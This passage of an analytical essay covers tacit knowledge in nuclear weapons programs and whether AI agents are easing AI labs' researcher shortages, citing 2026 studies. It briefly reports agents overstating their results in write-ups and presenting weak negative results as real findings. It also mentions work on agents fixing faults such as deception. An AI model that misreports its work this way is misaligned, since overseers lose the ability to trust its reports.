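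Dennis expects a program without tacit knowledge to fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but not to stop. The delay gives governments that want to stop the program time for diplomacy or economic pressure.

### Knowledge spread across many specialists

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, thinks the knowledge of how to make a bomb lies mainly in the way many groups of specialists work together. He thinks the 50 designers carried only part of it.

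MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews offer much evidence for this. Designers' drawings never specified everything, so workers in the production plants learned how to fill the gaps. When a part arrived with a small scratch, the plant had to ask the designers whether it mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon. Senior colleagues also reviewed every design proposal before it went into production.

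This would also explain why Britain struggled. Its scientists had worked in many parts of Los Alamos, but twenty-odd people couldn't bring home the routines of a laboratory of thousands. A country that hired a few retired designers would have the same problem.

The United States later lost part of this shared knowledge by accident. In the 1980s it made a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for a submarine-launched warhead. About two decades later, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which was responsible for the warheads, wanted to refurbish them but no longer knew how to make Fogbank, even though the weapons laboratories still had designers. The agency had kept few records, and almost everyone who had worked on production had retired or left, according to a government report quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts*.

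GAO, the congressional auditor, reports in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the agency spent $69 million on the problem and finished the first refurbished warhead a year late. The auditors put much of the blame on management. The new Fogbank plant opened about a year behind an unrealistic schedule, and the agency didn't practice the process in its pilot plant as planned. So lost knowledge explains only part of the delay.

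The agency said in a reply published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that it had solved the problems and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. It could solve them because the rest of the American weapons industry was still working. Rebuilding one lost process contributed to a delay of a year or more, a much smaller setback than having to reinvent the bomb.

A country would therefore have to give up much more than its designers to make disarmament hard to reverse. Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that it would have to dismantle the whole system of materials, skills and institutions behind the weapons, and that losing tacit knowledge is one part of this. The laboratories are working to prevent such a loss. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) recently devoted an issue of its magazine to preserving, protecting and sharing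 what its staff know.

### How skill becomes equipment

Know-how can also become less scarce when people build it into machines. Laboratories standardized the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, and manufacturers then built a machine to carry it out. Dennis points out that a new user doesn't need to have studied with Kary Mullis, who invented the method. They only have to learn to operate the machine. Laboratories depend on the manufacturer instead, but one manufacturer can supply thousands of them.

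Parts of nuclear weapons work have changed in a similar way. At Los Alamos during the war, a group of women, many of them married to the scientists, spent weeks doing calculations on mechanical calculators. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that by the mid-1990s, anyone could cheaply buy a computer as fast as those the weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s. Buyers could also get commercial versions of some of the laboratories' programs, along with specialized furnaces and measuring instruments.

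Iraq's nuclear program began in the mid-1970s and had plenty of money, computing power and published research. It bought much of its equipment from companies in Europe, the United States and Japan. Yet when the Gulf War ended the program in 1991, Iraq had neither a finished design nor enough fissile material for a bomb. One assessment attributed this to a "lack of skilled personnel." The program had other setbacks too, since Israel bombed its reactor in 1981 and other governments intercepted some of its purchases. But even with the equipment they had bought, Iraq's engineers had to develop much of the technology themselves.

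Libya tried to buy a complete weapons program from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Dennis doubts anyone in Libya could have used it, and thinks the country would have depended on its supplier for every skill it lacked.

These machines replaced skills that people had already turned into a routine. The DNA-copying machine does the same job in every laboratory, but Iraq's engineers had to combine their purchases into something they had never built before. Software does for AI developers some of what the machine did for biologists. Anyone can download the Olmo team's code and run each stage of training without working out the procedure themselves, but someone who wants a larger or better model still has to decide what to change.

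## Will AI systems end the shortage of researchers?

Software may eventually make that decision too. An AI agent is a model that works on a task by itself, writing code, running it and reading the results. A laboratory that needs another engineer has to find one, outbid its rivals and wait while the newcomer learns the job. If an agent can do the work instead, the laboratory can quickly start as many copies as its chips can run. The shortage of people would then become a shortage of compute, and human talent would stay scarce only for the tasks that AI still does badly.

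Those tasks can matter a great deal. Tadepalli models research as many tasks, only some of which AI can do. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another (the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.61), since writing ten times as much code doesn't make up for running the wrong experiments. The table uses Tadepalli's formula to show the research output of a laboratory with a fixed human staff, as a multiple of what the staff would produce alone.

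| AI labor compared with human labor | AI can do half of the tasks | AI can do 90% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 times as much | 5.5 | 68 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | about 370 |

If AI can do half of the tasks, going from 10 to 100 times as much AI labor raises output by only about a quarter. People are the bottleneck in that case, because they must still do the other half no matter how many chips the laboratory buys. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the same increase multiplies output by six, so chips are the bottleneck.

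The figures depend heavily on σ. Over Tadepalli's range of 0 to 0.83, the ceiling for a laboratory that has automated half of its tasks runs from 2 to 59 times. The formula also leaves out the chips needed for experiments, and a hundred agents may not be able to share the work. According to Mantell and Stewart, Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues that standard models don't account for how hard it is to divide research and combine the results.

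The supply of AI labor is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. By comparison, Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are already scarce there. On August 7, 2026, the company restricted its GPT-6 Astra model to more secure computers because early tests suggested it might have dangerous hacking skills. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. About 85% of the freed chips went to work on other models. If OpenAI had been short of people or ideas, more of those chips would probably have sat idle. But the new experiments may have been much less valuable than the ones they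 replaced.

### How much research agents already do

At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000 worth. In total, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor.

Usage has recently been doubling about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. At $600 a day, agents cost about $150,000 per working year. Three more doublings would bring that to $1.2 million, close to Anthropic's average pay. OpenAI's real cost is probably lower, because customer prices normally include a profit.

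These figures measure how much agents work, not what they achieve. An agent that spends all night on a hopeless idea counts as much as one that finds something. OpenAI also checked whether agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once.

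Agents seem to be replacing some of the know-how that researchers used to get from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Employees told the company that agents are very good at fixing problems with its internal research systems. If so, a new employee no longer has to find the one engineer who knows why a job keeps crashing.

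High-level planning still makes up a tiny share of what agents write at OpenAI. That share may understate the agents' role in planning, since a plan can be much shorter than the code that carries it out. Anthropic made a stronger claim in June, saying that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. But the few decisions that people still make could be the most important ones, such as what the company trains next.

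OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per person running them also rose during 2026, and that August's figure was the highest since it began tracking this in January 2025. But its compute also grew a great deal over that period, so the increase may be due more to chips than to agents. And more experiments do not necessarily lead to more discoveries.

### Research with a score to improve

Agents do best when a computer can quickly check whether an idea worked. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, got a score and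 tried again.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Together they covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The agents were also cheap. Five agents at about $4 an hour each cost at most $960 for a full search, and chips at $2 an hour would add up to $480 more. The study paid researchers $150 an hour, so eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

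However, the researchers couldn't test their ideas and revise them, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. People also chose the faults and the tests. More surprisingly, agents did not do measurably better on this kind of problem when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction.

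Methods developed on small models may also fail on commercial ones. *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, an online summary of an earlier Anthropic study with a similar design, reports that the agents' best method improved Claude Sonnet 4 by only half a point, which could be chance. Chen and colleagues had more success when they moved to larger models, but most were still far below frontier size.

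More compute helps agents do AI research. The startup Intology tested Locus, its AI research system, on improving open-weight models. Locus beat the human baseline when it had huge amounts of compute, Import AI (2026) reports. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI systems completing software tasks that would take people months or years, as long as the results are easy to check.

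Many of the gains that agents find are small. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that worked for about two days on a program for training small language models. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that together sped up training by around 11%. The programmer Andrej Karpathy had worked on the same code by hand and missed these improvements. In a public contest to train a model as good as GPT-2 quickly, entrants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes since May 2024. Only four of the improvements, all recent, are labeled as AI-assisted. So people made most of the 32-fold gain, though they had a long head start.

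Inventing a new method seems harder for agents, even when they have a score to guide them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to match a recent human invention they had never seen, a method that trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew about the method.

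The two studies compare agents with very different human work. The researchers in Chen and colleagues' study had at most a day and could not run experiments. Owen and Bye compared agents with a method that its inventors had already tested and found good enough to publish. The first comparison favors agents and the second favors people, so agents can beat most people's first ideas and still fall well short of a good published one. Owen and Bye's result also comes from a single invention, and agents might do better or worse on another.

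### Research without a score

Many research questions have no score for an AI system to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional credit to spend on chips. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission, giving one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

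The two agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human authors. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and presented them as real findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and none was accepted. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections the human authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

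Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so compute wasn't the bottleneck here. They lacked the judgment to see that their work wasn't good enough and start again. Agents in Chen and colleagues' study hardly needed that judgment, because a bad method soon got a low score.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and found almost all of the same failures. Stronger models have come out since.

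*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgment more directly. It asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had rated. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

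The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the test can't rank the models reliably. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues raised it to 77% by having them talk through their differences, then keeping only strong opinions and pairs with clearly different scores. Human judgment may therefore be less reliable than the term "research taste" implies, and some of it seems to come from discussion with colleagues, which would make it partly organizational know-how.

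*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares the research that AI agents propose with what human researchers went on to publish. Experts reviewed AI proposals that resembled none of the human work and human papers that resembled none of the AI proposals, without knowing which were which. They judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed. The comparison somewhat favors people, because researchers seldom publish ideas that fail.

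In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and produced five complete papers. AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty low and thought they might suit a workshop but not a main conference. A person set the research area in one or two sentences, which changed what kind of work the agents did. A little human direction can therefore have a large effect, which helps explain how agents could do most of the work while the people directing them remain scarce.

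The list of tasks that need people is getting shorter. In February 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho tried to get AI to do parts of his job, and it failed at every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October, the best models scored 65% on a larger set of Epoch AI's work, including planning research projects. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but AI clearly improved over those eight months.

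### Whom OpenAI and Anthropic still hire

Anthropic seems to be changing the kind of people it looks for rather than hiring fewer, which suggests that agents are not yet replacing researchers in general. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. It also reports that hiring managers now put more emphasis on judgment and the ability to work independently, and less on specialist knowledge and the skill to carry out a plan.

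By August, agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, counting only agents that people use interactively. Human attention has become the bottleneck, since even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees respond by building tools to monitor agents, so some of the labor that agents save goes into supervising them.

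AI agents should make people with good judgment more valuable, for the same reason that large compute budgets do. A researcher who directs fifty agents can waste or save far more than one who works alone. Anthropic's high average pay is consistent with this, though the rise in its stock's value could also explain it.

OpenAI is also still hiring. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at both companies. *OpenAI hiring trends*, from the job-alert site FirstIn, counted 749 openings across 33 OpenAI teams on August 21, 2026. Of the ten that had been open longest, some for more than two years, three were for researchers or research engineers, three were for engineers who collect or manage data, and one was for a specialist in the software that lets chips exchange data.

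Old postings are weak evidence of a shortage, although one might expect people for these jobs to stay scarce. A company may keep a posting open for years because it hires many people through it. The total also includes jobs outside research, and a laboratory with fast-growing revenue may need more staff even if each person gets much more done.

Hiring fewer junior researchers could cause a shortage later. If agents run most of the experiments, fewer people will develop judgment by watching experiments fail. This matters little if AI systems develop good judgment within a few years, but if they don't, laboratories may have stopped training the people they need most.

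### Leaders with private models and followers who rent

A laboratory can use its newest model before anyone else. Spending on agents at OpenAI rose steeply in late July, and Willison (2026) guesses that this was when employees got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI's researchers had, for at least a few weeks, a better assistant than their rivals could buy.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has raised the productivity of AI research by about 9% since coding agents appeared, which gives a rough idea of how much such an advantage matters. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about 8 points, so a laboratory that used only open-weight models would be about half as productive as one with the best closed model. Renting closed models would remove most of this disadvantage, as long as the leader is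 willing to sell access. If the leader's private model is three points better than the models a follower can rent, the leader would be only about 30% more productive.

Renting AI agents is cheap by this industry's standards. At $4 an hour, $10 million buys 2.5 million agent hours, about what 1,250 people work in a year. But in Chen and colleagues' study, each agent also had a chip for its experiments, which would add $5 million at $2 an hour. The Rundown AI points out that followers also need good ways of working with agents, people to supervise them and money for repeated runs. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its agents takes about 20% as much compute as running them.

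A company that rents an agent also doesn't get the leader's unpublished results. Inside OpenAI or Anthropic, an agent could in principle read the records of thousands of failed experiments, and it can't resign and take what it has learned to a competitor. Much of the know-how that now spreads when researchers change jobs might then stay inside the company, although a thief could copy any records that an agent can use.

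The leader's advantage would grow if AI research began to speed itself up. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on the index now raises research productivity by 9%, and that it would have to raise it by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They call their calculation tentative and think the effect has been growing. Such an acceleration happens in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations.

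The speedup from agents might not last long, because they speed up some parts of the work more than others. If two steps of training each use half of the compute, and agents cut one of them to a tenth of what it used before, the total falls by 45%. Even if that step needed no compute at all, the total would fall by only half, and any further savings would have to come from the other step.

AI labor would also change the balance between countries. China now has more published AI researchers than the United States, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If both countries used the same share of their compute to run equally efficient agents, the United States could run about seven times as many. China's larger pool of researchers would then be a smaller advantage, except in work that agents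 can't yet do.
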